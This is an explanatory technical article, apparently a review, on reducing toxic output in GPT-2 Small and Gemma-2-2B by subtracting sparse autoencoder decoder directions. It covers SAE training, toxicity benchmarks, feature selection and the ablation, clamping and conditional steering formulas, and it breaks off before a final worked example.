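# Steering small language models away from toxic text with sparse autoencoder decoder directions

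## What are sparse autoencoders and decoder directions?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal state of a larger one. While a language model runs, its state is a long list of numbers that people can't interpret. The SAE rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands, and many of those directions match something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical form. Some match profanity, insults and slurs. Subtracting one of these from the model's state while it generates text tends to make the text less toxic. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran the first comprehensive test of this method, on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B.

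### The vector that runs through a transformer

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The program can pick the most likely token every time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B are both transformers, the design used in most current language models.

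A transformer first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's vector separately. Each part computes an update from the vector and adds it to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

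Because the layers pass information to each other only through this sum, anything added to the stream stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it. An experimenter can therefore add or subtract a vector at a middle layer, and the later layers will compute with the altered stream. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) explains that an edit at one token can influence later text but not earlier text, because attention in these models lets a token draw only on the tokens before it, not on those after it.

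### Concepts as directions

Usually, no single number inside a language model tracks a concept such as "insult". Individual neurons tend to be polysemantic. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, explain that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts, and one concept may spread across many neurons. There is even less reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to represent concepts, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole stream together with all the matrices that touch it would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

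The linear representation hypothesis holds instead that a model encodes a concept as a direction in the space of activations (more generally, as a linear subspace), so that the extent of a vector along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present. Jørgensen and Hansen note that researchers still contest it to some degree. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives superposition as a hypothesised cause of polysemanticity. In superposition, a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions by using directions that are not fully perpendicular. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, a concept that is strongly present also registers faintly along the directions of its neighbours. This interference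 is manageable if only a few concepts are present at any one token.

If both hypotheses hold, there is a hidden list of directions that can be inferred only from the vectors. An SAE tries to recover this list without labelled examples. It returns a dictionary of directions even if the hypotheses are wrong, so the quality of each entry has to be tested empirically.

### Encoder, decoder and a worked example

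Let $x$ be the residual stream at one token, a vector of $d$ numbers. The SAE has $N$ hidden units, where $N$ is much larger than $d$, and it works in two steps:

$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies $x$ by a matrix of weights, adds a bias (a constant offset), and applies an activation function $\sigma$ that sets most of the $N$ results to zero and leaves none negative. The second line is the decoder, which builds $\hat{x}$, an approximation of the original vector. Each hidden unit is a *feature*, and the number it takes in $h$ is its *feature activation*. (Some researchers say "latent" for the unit, to keep it apart from whatever concept the model itself may represent.) Feature $f$ owns one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and this column is its *decoder direction*, $v_f$. Written out,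 the decoder is just a weighted sum:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + h_1 v_1 + h_2 v_2 + \dots + h_N v_N$$

Most of the weights are zero at any given token, so most of the terms vanish.

Suppose the residual stream had three dimensions, the SAE had four features, and the vector at some token was (2.5, 1.9, 2.4).

| Term | Decoder direction | Feature activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | (2, 0, 0) |
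| Insult | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3 | (0, 1.8, 2.4) |
| Cooking | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Place name | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Decoder bias | | | (0.5, 0, 0) |
| **Sum** | | | **(2.5, 1.8, 2.4)** |

Two of the four features rebuild the vector almost exactly, with an error of 0.1 in the second coordinate. The table also shows the insult feature's contribution, (0, 1.8, 2.4), and the direction along which an experimenter would push to reduce it.

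The cooking feature's direction overlaps with the insult direction, as superposition predicts. If the encoder simply measured how far the vector extends along (0, 1, 0), it would register 1.9 units of cooking in a sentence with no food in it. A trained encoder can avoid most of this with different weights, such as (0, 1, −0.75), which give 1.9 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 0.1 because the third weight subtracts the insult's contribution. So a feature's encoder weights and decoder direction generally differ. Jørgensen and Hansen treat the encoder as a detector, whose weights may partly serve to cancel other signals. They steer with decoder directions because they treat the decoder as the generative half, whose directions represent the concept more naturally.

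Researchers can also use a technique called the logit lens to find the tokens most associated with a decoder direction. Arad and colleagues treat the direction as though it were the residual stream leaving the last layer. They pass it through the model's final normalisation, multiply it by the unembedding matrix, and list the tokens with the highest scores. For one Gemma 2 feature, the list began with variants of "hair".

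### Training, and the two activation functions

The encoder in the example left a reading of 0.1 for cooking. What becomes of it depends on $\sigma$. The older choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. It would let the 0.1 through and count cooking as active. JumpReLU has a threshold $\theta$ for each feature, which the SAE learns in training:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

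With a threshold of 0.2, the cooking reading drops to zero while the insult reading of 3 passes through unchanged. A ReLU encoder could also zero the cooking reading with a lower bias, but that would reduce every genuine reading too. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. Their main argument is that a threshold separates whether a feature is active from how strongly it is active.

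Training adjusts all the weights to make one quantity, the loss, as small as possible over millions or billions of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(h)$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises feature activity, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. The most direct penalty is the number of active features, known as L0. In the example, leaving cooking out adds 0.01 to the squared error and removes one $\lambda$ from the penalty, so it lowers the loss whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.01. The same trade-off between faithfulness and sparsity applies throughout training.

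The number of active features is hard to minimise with gradient-based training, because a small change to a weight usually leaves it unchanged. Earlier SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the activations, known as L1. This causes shrinkage, where the SAE underestimates a feature every time it fires. For example, if only the insult feature is active, with a true strength of 3 and an activation of $a$, the loss is $(3 - a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is smallest at $a = 3 - \lambda/2$. An L0 penalty doesn't cause shrinkage, because it is the same whether the activation is 3 or 300. To make L0 trainable, Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate how shifting each threshold would change the average loss, using the readings in a narrow window around that threshold. Training lowers the threshold if features near it improve the reconstruction by more than $\lambda$, and raises it otherwise. On Gemma 2 9B,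 a larger relative of the model discussed here, the resulting SAEs matched or beat two other designs in reconstruction at equal sparsity.

SAE decoder directions are usually held at length one, which matters for steering. Without this constraint, an SAE trained with an L1 penalty could lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) uses the same constraint, although its SAEs are trained with an L0 penalty. When directions have length one, a feature's activation equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction.

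### Two small models and their public SAEs

OpenAI released GPT-2 Small in 2019, and Google released Gemma-2-2B in 2024. Both are base models, trained only to predict text, with no later training to follow instructions or decline requests. Goyal and colleagues used SAEs that others had already trained for every layer of both models.

| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 120 million | 2.6 billion |
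| Layers | 12 | 26 |
| Width of the residual stream | 768 | 2,304 |
| Public SAEs | Joseph Bloom, February 2024 | Gemma Scope, August 2024 |
| Features per SAE | 24,576 | 16,384 or 65,536 |
| Activation function | ReLU | JumpReLU |
| Sparsity penalty | L1 | L0 |
| SAE training data | 300 million tokens | 4 or 8 billion tokens |
| Layers in *Breaking Bad Tokens* | 5 and 10 | 10 and 20 |

Joseph Bloom described the GPT-2 set in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). At layer 5, an average of 44 of the roughly 25,000 features fire on a token, and together they account for 94.9% of the variance in the stream. At layer 10, the figures are 54 features and 91.1%. The reconstruction loses some information the model uses. When Bloom replaced the stream with it, the model's prediction loss rose from 3.3 to 3.45 at layer 5 and to 3.52 at layer 10. A steering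 experiment can avoid most of this damage by subtracting directions from the original vector instead of replacing it with the reconstruction.

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's suite of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 family. For Gemma-2-2B, it covers every layer at the two widths in the table, so researchers can test whether a larger dictionary gives better directions. The smaller Gemma dictionary has about 7 features per dimension of the residual stream, compared with 32 in Bloom's SAEs. The same layer number also refers to slightly different places in the two sets. Both count from zero, but Gemma Scope reads the stream after the numbered layer, while Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists Bloom's SAE for layer 6 as reading the stream just before that layer.

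The two models differ in size, age, training data and type of SAE, so when steering works better on one of them, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference is responsible.

Researchers choose such small models mostly because SAEs are available for them. Goyal and colleagues picked theirs because public SAEs existed and earlier interpretability work had studied both models, and they leave open whether their results would carry over to larger chat models. Bloom gives a similar reason for using GPT-2 Small, calling it a kind of "prototypical object of study". Small models also require less computation. One of Bloom's SAEs took about three hours to train, while Lieberum and colleagues used over a fifth of GPT-3's training computation and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. SAEs have since become available for more models, and Gemma Scope 2, from 2025, covers Gemma 3 models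 from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. GPT-2 Small is still in use, and Neuronpedia lists new interpretability tools for it dated November 2026.

### What counts as toxic

Goyal and colleagues define toxicity narrowly, as profanity, vulgarity and derogatory remarks in English. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out other languages and doesn't treat hateful or extremist language as a separate category. It also doesn't cover dangerous instructions or false statements, which other safety research addresses.

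In practice, toxic text is whatever a classifier scores as toxic. Goyal and colleagues use Detoxify, an open-source set of classifiers that Laura Hanu and the company Unitary published in 2020. The classifiers are language models trained on online comments that people had rated. According to Unitary's model card for *unbiased toxic roberta*, one of the set, up to ten annotators judged each comment, and "toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to be somewhat likely to make a reader leave the discussion. The classifier gives each new text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. *Evaluating Large Language Models with fmeval* (2024) describes a version that adds six narrower scores, including insult, threat and identity attack. A single word can change the toxicity score greatly. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, the sentence "I am tired of writing this stupid essay"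 scores 99.70%, and without "stupid" it scores 0.05%.

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built *RealToxicityPrompts*, the standard set of prompts for testing whether a language model produces toxic text. They started from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, scored its sentences with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, and drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They then split each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the prompt. Of the 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 are themselves toxic, with a score of at least 0.5. When Gehman and colleagues sampled 25 continuations per prompt, GPT-2 Small produced at least one toxic continuation for 88% of the toxic prompts and for 48% of the others.

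Detoxification studies usually test models on a harder subset of the prompts. Gehman and colleagues found 1,225 prompts for which all five unmodified models they tested produced a continuation scoring 0.9. Many of these prompts are already toxic, and others stop where an insult is the natural next word. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives a sample prompt from the dataset: "So, I'm starting to think she's full of ...". Goyal and colleagues use a "challenging" subset of 1,199 prompts, as does *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026), which studies a different method. They let the model continue each prompt by up to 20 tokens, always choosing the most likely token, and average the Detoxify scores of the continuations. A low average on this subset shows that a model has stopped swearing in response to prompts that invite it, but is a poor guide to how often the model would swear in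 ordinary use.

The web pages behind the prompts come from an open replica of GPT-2 Small's training data, and Bloom trained the model's SAEs on the same replica. Gemma-2-2B has no such connection to the dataset.

Choosing Detoxify over Perspective has turned out to be practical, because Perspective is shutting down and anyone can download Detoxify and run it. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counted 61 papers that used Perspective to evaluate language models, but Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will stay active only until December 31, 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score new text with Perspective, the classifier that sorted the prompts.

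## How are toxicity-related features found?

Each SAE for GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2-2B has at least 16,384 features, and only a small fraction of them relate to toxic language. Researchers find these by running text through the model and ranking the features by how they activate. Which features they find depends on the text and the ranking method.

### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Researchers first looked for toxic directions in GPT-2 without SAEs. More than a year before *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer relative of GPT-2 Small, in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They started with a linear probe, a classifier that learns a single direction and scores a text by how far its residual stream extends along that direction. They trained the probe on the last layer, using most of a set of 561,808 online comments labelled toxic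 or non-toxic. It classified 94% of the held-out comments correctly.

A probe can detect toxicity without showing which parts of the model produce it, so Lee and colleagues next searched the model's own weights. The output of an MLP is a sum over its hidden units:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly the residual stream $x$ triggers unit $i$, and the value vector $v_i$ is what the unit then adds to the stream. An SAE's encoder weights and decoder directions have much the same relationship, but they belong to a separate network, while the key and value vectors are part of the model itself. Lee and colleagues collected the 128 value vectors closest in direction to the probe and looked up which tokens each one promotes. One in layer 19 promotes swear words, one in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and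 one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace" and "coward". So the model had several toxic directions, some of which did not involve swearing.

Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer made the output less toxic. On the 1,199 challenging prompts, the average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.305 with the layer 19 vector and to 0.245 with the probe's direction. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 21.7 to between 23 and 24. The original model continued the prompt "You are such a piece of" with a swear word, while the altered model continued it with "work".

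Lee and colleagues also trained the model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make the better of two continuations more likely. This lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic value vectors. Instead, many tiny changes across the layers shifted the residual stream away from the key vectors that trigger those value vectors. When Lee and colleagues made just seven of these key vectors ten times longer, the score rose back to 0.458. They suggested that developers might add "suppression heads", extra layers that suppress unwanted behaviour, and Goyal and colleagues propose using SAEs for this.

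### Ranking features on a list of toxic words

Goyal and colleagues don't need labelled comments to find their features. They write a sequence of profane, vulgar and derogatory terms, run it through the model, and pass the residual stream at one layer to the SAE. This gives every feature an activation on every token of the sequence. They then rank the features in two ways:

- **Maximum activation.** The score is the feature's highest activation anywhere in the sequence, $\max_j h_f(x_j)$, where $x_j$ is the residual stream at token $j$. They keep the top five features.
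- **Frequency.** The score is the number of tokens on which the feature fires at all, however weakly. They keep the top ten.

Finally, they read each feature's automatically generated explanation on Neuronpedia and discard features that seem irrelevant. This leaves three to eight features per layer for each ranking.

They did this at two layers of each model, one near the middle and one towards the end, and they acknowledge that other layers might give different results. They used layers 5 and 10 in GPT-2 Small, and layers 10 and 20 in Gemma-2-2B. Allowing for the different numbering of the two sets of SAEs, the earlier SAE in both models reads the residual stream about 42% of the way through the layers, and the later one just over 80%.

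Goyal and colleagues tried the surviving features one at a time, subtracting each direction from every token, and reported the one that reduced toxicity most. The steering experiment is therefore the last step of the selection. These are the winners, each identified by its position in the dictionary for that layer:

| Model and layer | Chosen by frequency | Chosen by maximum activation |
|---|---|---|
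| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | 22454 | 21237 |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 10 | 10177 | 10177 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 14326 | 11992 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 7579 | 13324 |

The two rankings led to the same feature only once, at layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. The main results use the features chosen by frequency, because they worked better overall.

### What the selected features respond to

One odd selected feature, 21237, has two explanations on Neuronpedia, written by different language models. One model described it as responding to words related to profanity or vulgar acts, and the other to terms about professional conduct. Its decoder direction promotes the tokens " prof", "anity", "aned", "essor", "iler" and "usion", among others. All but the first of these complete a word that starts with "prof": profanity, profaned, professor, profiler, profusion. The feature therefore probably represents a piece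 of spelling, which may explain why the two descriptions differ, and a word list containing "profanity" could easily have triggered it. Subtracting its direction still made GPT-2 Small less toxic, so a feature's apparent meaning isn't a reliable guide to its effect.

The feature also fires very rarely, on 0.017% of the tokens in Neuronpedia's sample, or about one in 5,900. For two of the other winning features, 10177 in GPT-2 Small and 14326 in Gemma-2-2B, Goyal and colleagues ran 100 batches of text through the SAEs and found that fewer than 0.5% of the activations were above zero.

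SAE features normally fire on few tokens, so a low firing rate is weak evidence that a feature is specialised. Bloom's layer 10 SAE, for example, has 54 active features per token out of 24,576, so its average feature fires on 0.22% of tokens. The texts that trigger a feature are better evidence, and Goyal and colleagues report that their features fire on only a few sequences, which relate to toxicity.

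Feature 11968 at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small fires on 0.679% of tokens, about 40 times as often as feature 21237. Neuronpedia lists two explanations for it, "curse words" and informal expressions of strong emotion or opinion. The second looks more accurate, because the feature promotes "haha", a winking face and rows of exclamation marks as well as one common swear word, and it suppresses "Proceedings" and "Directorate". Subtracting this direction to reduce swearing would also push the model towards the style of an official report. Goyal and colleagues don't name feature 11968 among their top features, but a feature this broad could score well on frequency.

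### Comparing toxic text with neutral text

A list of swear words shows which features respond to swear words, but not which of them also respond to ordinary writing. Contrastive selection measures both. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, use it to find toxicity features in Gemma-2-2B and in Llama 3.1 8B, a larger model from Meta. They take a set $T$ of toxic texts and a comparison set $C$ of neutral ones and compute a difference for each feature $i$:

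$$\Delta_i = m_i(T) - m_i(C), \qquad m_i(A) = \frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{x \in A} h_i(x)$$

$h_i(x)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on text $x$, and $m_i(A)$ is its average over the texts in a set $A$. A feature with the same average activation on toxic and neutral texts gets a score of zero. Eshraghi and colleagues keep the ten features with the largest scores, add up their decoder directions, and rescale the sum to length one. The ten directions have equal weight, so a feature selected by accident counts as much as the best one.

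Eshraghi and colleagues used 300 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with toxicity scores of at least 0.6 as the toxic set, and 300 with scores below 0.2 as the neutral set. They selected the prompts only by toxicity score, although they describe the neutral texts as matched controls. The two sets could also differ in topic, formality, or amount of dialogue, and any feature that tracks such a difference will get a high $\Delta_i$. They list the choice of texts among the things that steering quality depends on.

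This is a serious problem when the target concept is hard to define. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined candidate "reasoning" features in several models. For Gemma-2-2B, it used a language model to help analyse 40 candidates that didn't simply respond to particular tokens. None was a genuine reasoning feature, and 36 were confidently classed as confounds, such as formal sentence structure or the vocabulary of a particular subject. Toxicity should be easier, since much of it depends on particular words, but the same kind of error is possible.

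Pairs of sentences that differ only in toxicity would reduce the risk. Goyal and colleagues describe such a method on a workshop poster about *Breaking Bad Tokens*, although the paper itself uses a word list. They sample pairs from ParaDetox, a dataset that matches toxic sentences with detoxified versions, and rank features by the mean absolute difference in activation. Because the difference is absolute, a feature that fires mostly on the detoxified versions can also rank highly. Subtracting its direction could make the output worse, so somebody has to check the sign of each difference. The poster and the paper may describe different stages of the project, and the discrepancy matters to anyone trying to reproduce the feature selection.

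### A worked example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an SAE has five features, the word list has ten tokens, and each ranking keeps its top two features.

| Feature | Highest activation on the list | List tokens that trigger it | Mean on toxic text | Mean on neutral text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One particular slur | 14 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Swear words in general | 6 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
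| Informal writing | 4 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Contempt without swearing | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Politics | 0 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

Ranking by maximum activation selects the slur and general swearing features. Ranking by frequency selects the informal writing and general swearing features. The contrastive ranking selects the politics and contempt features, and omits both features that respond specifically to bad language.

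If a person then reads the labels and removes the features for informal writing and politics, maximum activation leaves two features, frequency leaves only general swearing, and the contrastive ranking leaves only contempt. No feature is on all three final lists, although the three methods started from the same dictionary.

The politics feature ranks first only because the toxic texts in this example happen to be more political. In sentence pairs like those in ParaDetox, both versions are usually about the same subject, so most of that difference would disappear.

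### What the rankings miss

The word-list method can miss features like the contempt feature, because many insults contain no word that would appear on a list of profanity. The vectors for "coward" and "arrogant" in GPT-2 Medium came from a search that began with labelled comments. The SAE dictionaries contain similar features. Neuronpedia describes feature 22330, at layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, as responding to negative adjectives for immoral or unethical behaviour. A list made up mostly of swear words might never trigger it.

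A list of words also lacks context. With no speaker or target, it can't distinguish a slur used as an attack from the same slur quoted in a news report, and it won't activate features for sarcasm or veiled threats. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss features for unclear or context-dependent toxicity. And if a model represents Spanish insults with separate features, an English list is unlikely to find them.

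Contrastive selection can pick up insults without swear words, provided that the person or classifier scoring the texts recognised them as toxic. Mistakes in the scores carry over to the selected features. Eshraghi and colleagues note that toxicity classifiers are known to be biased against text that mentions identity groups. If harmless sentences about a minority get high scores, features for that minority could end up on the list, and steering would then suppress mentions of the group along with the abuse. Averaging also ranks rare features lower, which is why the slur in the example comes last, though a rare slur may be what a developer most wants to block.

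All of these methods measure how features respond to text supplied to the model, rather than how they behave while the model writes. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes a safety feature in Gemma-2-2B that is inactive on the prompt and activates only during generation, so ranking features on prompts alone would miss it.

### Filtering by hand

Reading the explanations is a simple way to remove obvious mistakes, such as the politics feature in the example. It also lets a person see what the intervention will target before using it, which Goyal and colleagues regard as an advantage over methods that retrain the model. But it is slow, and it can only remove features from the top five or ten, not add relevant ones that ranked lower.

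The explanations are unreliable. A language model writes each one from tokens paired with the feature's activations, and two models can produce very different explanations of the same feature. Like feature 21237, feature 220 of the SAE at layer 0 has one explanation on Neuronpedia about profanity and another about professions. For feature 22725 at layer 11, one explanation is profanity and insults directed at others, and the other is the article "a". Both might be partly right, if the feature fires on the "a" in phrases like "what a loser". Whether someone keeps the feature would probably depend on which explanation they saw.

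Filtering by label also favours features with obvious labels. Neuronpedia labels feature 6549 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B "vulgar expressions and profanity", so it will pass easily. A feature that responds to condescension may have a vague label and fail, even if it ranked highly. The filter therefore tends to shift the selection back towards swear words, which the word list already favours.

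## How does a decoder direction become an intervention?

Goyal and colleagues steer with a feature's decoder direction, as most researchers do. The choice isn't obvious, because the SAE uses its encoder weights to detect toxic text.

### Why not the encoder weights?

Jørgensen and Hansen borrow their reason from brain imaging. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn neuroscientists that a classifier's weights don't show where in the brain a signal is. Their simplest example has two measurement channels. Channel 1 records the signal of interest, $s$, plus a distractor, $d$, such as a heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the distractor:

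$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 recovers $s$ exactly, so the best detector has the weights (1, −1). But the signal is present only in channel 1, so its direction is (1, 0). Haufe and colleagues call the detector's weights a filter and the signal's direction a pattern. The best filter would match the pattern if it only had to amplify the signal, but it also has to cancel everything else, so the two differ. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a channel that carries no information about the answer.

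Suppose someone wants to remove the signal from the data. Subtracting $s$ units of the pattern leaves $(d, d)$, which is what the channels would record with no signal present. Subtracting $s/2$ units of the filter leaves $(d + s/2,\ d + s/2)$. The detector's output is zero in both cases, but subtracting the filter also makes the heartbeat stronger.

The same thing can happen in an SAE. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the cooking feature had the decoder direction (0, 1, 0) and the encoder weights (0, 1, −0.75), where the −0.75 cancelled insults. Subtracting one unit of those encoder weights to stop the model writing about food would change the stream by (0, −1, 0.75). In terms of decoder directions, that is 1.56 units less cooking and 0.94 units more insult, so it would make the model ruder.

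Haufe and colleagues also prove that every linear detector has exactly one matching pattern. For a single signal, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between the data and the detector's output. The proof only covers cases with no more signals than channels. An SAE has many more features than the stream has dimensions, and its activation function isn't linear, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. Haufe and colleagues think that nonlinear models are just as hard to interpret, though. They also point out that the quality of the patterns depends on the decomposition. If an SAE has divided the stream into the wrong pieces, its decoder directions will describe those pieces. Their argument is a good reason to prefer the decoder direction to the encoder weights, but it can't show that a particular direction represents toxicity.

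### Ablating and clamping

The gentlest intervention is feature ablation, which sets the activation of the toxic feature to zero and leaves the other features alone:

$$h_f \rightarrow 0$$

The effect on the model depends on what happens to the part of the stream that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2024 paper on making a model refuse harmful requests, describes decoding the edited activations and passing the reconstruction to the next part of the model. The model then also loses everything the SAE missed. Jørgensen and Hansen avoid this by computing the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, before the edit and adding it back afterwards. Everything then cancels except the contribution of the edited feature:

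$$x' = (\hat{x} - h_f v_f) + e = x - h_f v_f$$

If the experimenter keeps the autoencoder's reconstruction error, ablating a feature subtracts exactly that feature's contribution along its decoder direction. Goyal and colleagues write that the decoder direction becomes inactive but don't specify whether they add the error back. The choice matters most for GPT-2 Small, where Bloom found that swapping in the reconstruction makes the model's predictions worse even without any feature edits.

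Clamping generalises ablation by setting the activation to any chosen value $c$. With the error kept, the formula becomes:

$$x' = x + (c - h_f)\, v_f$$

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used clamping to steer Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic.

### Subtracting a fixed amount

Constant steering ignores the current activation of the feature and subtracts the same vector from every token:

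$$x' = x - \alpha_f v_f, \qquad \alpha_f = s \cdot m_f$$

Here $m_f$ is the feature's maximum activation, $s$ is the steering strength (0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 or 2.5), and their product $\alpha_f$ is the steering factor. If the decoder direction has length one, the steering factor is also the length of the subtracted vector. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) scales each direction to length one before using it.

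Clamping sets a feature to a fixed level, while subtraction moves the residual stream a fixed distance along the decoder direction. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, prefers the fixed distance because clamping can raise the feature on some tokens and lower it on others. Clamping to 10, for example, lowers a feature that was at 15 and raises one that was at 2. Feature activations are never negative, so clamping to zero or lower can't raise them. For detoxification, both methods therefore push in the right direction. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, includes both and uses the fixed distance for its main results.

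Subtraction also requires only one vector from the SAE, so the experimenter doesn't need to run the SAE while the model generates text. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses decoder directions this way to keep reconstruction error out of the edited stream.

Goyal and colleagues' formula for constant steering sums over all the toxic features they identified at a layer. In their constant steering experiments, however, they used one feature at a time, because steering with several at once may degrade the text. With a steering factor of 40, one feature would move the stream by 40 units. Five features with that factor each would move it by about 89 units if their directions were perpendicular, and by up to 200 if the directions were nearly the same.

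Researchers also differ on which tokens to steer. The formulas in *Breaking Bad Tokens* cover every token in the sequence, and *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* states that its edits apply to the prompt as well as to each new token. Jørgensen and Hansen also edit the marker at the start of the text. Duan changes only the last token of each context, and by a single unit, a far smaller intervention than any Goyal and colleagues tried.

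### Why the steering factor uses the maximum

Features have different activation ranges, so subtracting 20 units may be a huge change for one and trivial for another. Multiplying the strength by each feature's maximum activation puts them on a common scale, where a strength of 1 equals the feature's largest observed contribution. *Easily Evaluate SAE-Steered Models with EleutherAI*, a tutorial, reports a maximum observed activation of 125.39 for a feature for dogs at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B. For this feature, strengths from 0.5 to 2.5 would correspond to steering factors from about 63 to 313.

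Goyal and colleagues first tried scaling the decoder direction by the feature's mean activation, and by the mean plus two standard deviations. Neither was large enough to make the text noticeably less toxic, because a toxic feature has zero activation on nearly every token and the mean includes those zeros. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 200, usually at about 10, and has a maximum of 40. Its mean is 0.05, and the mean plus two standard deviations is only about 1.5. At strength 2.5, the experimenter would subtract about 0.1 units using the mean, under 4 using the mean plus two standard deviations, and 100 using the maximum. The mean over only the tokens where the feature fires would be about 10, which might have been a reasonable scale, but Goyal and colleagues don't report trying it.

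One weakness of the maximum is that a single token determines it. One unusual document can double the steering factor, and searching more text can raise the maximum but never lower it. Goyal and colleagues use the maximum over the SAE's training data, while *AxBench* takes its values from Neuronpedia for the main results. Two teams could therefore steer the same feature at the same nominal strength and subtract different amounts. Jørgensen and Hansen test clamping values from 100 to 575 instead of using the maximum, and choose the best value for each feature.

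### Steering only when a toxic feature fires

Constant steering alters harmless text as much as toxic text. Goyal and colleagues therefore add two conditional versions, which subtract the vector only if a toxic feature crosses a trigger threshold $\tau_f$. In per-input steering, one such token is enough to switch on steering for the whole sequence:

$$x'_j = x_j - \sum_f \alpha_f\, M_f\, v_f, \qquad M_f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_f \cdot x_k > \tau_f \text{ for any token } k \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

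In per-token steering, each token has its own switch:

$$x'_j = x_j - \sum_f \alpha_f\, M_{j,f}\, v_f, \qquad M_{j,f} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w_f \cdot x_j > \tau_f \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The vector $w_f$ holds the feature's encoder weights, so these methods use the SAE's encoder to detect toxicity and its decoder directions to reduce it. Per-token steering subtracts the directions of all the features that a token triggers, but per-input steering applies only the triggered feature with the highest activation.

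Per-token steering can act too late, because a transformer predicts each token from the vector at the token before it. If a prompt ends in "full of" and the toxic feature doesn't fire on "of", per-token steering doesn't change the vector from which the model predicts the swear word that comes next. The feature may fire once the swear word is in the text, but the subtraction can then affect only what follows. Per-input steering avoids this delay if an earlier word in the prompt has already triggered the feature. A feature that fires when the model is about to predict a swear word would also avoid it, and such features seem more likely to be found in later layers, which are closer to the prediction.

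### A worked example

Suppose a toxic feature has a maximum activation of 40 and fires at 5 on one token of a mildly rude sentence. The table shows how many units each method subtracts along the decoder direction.

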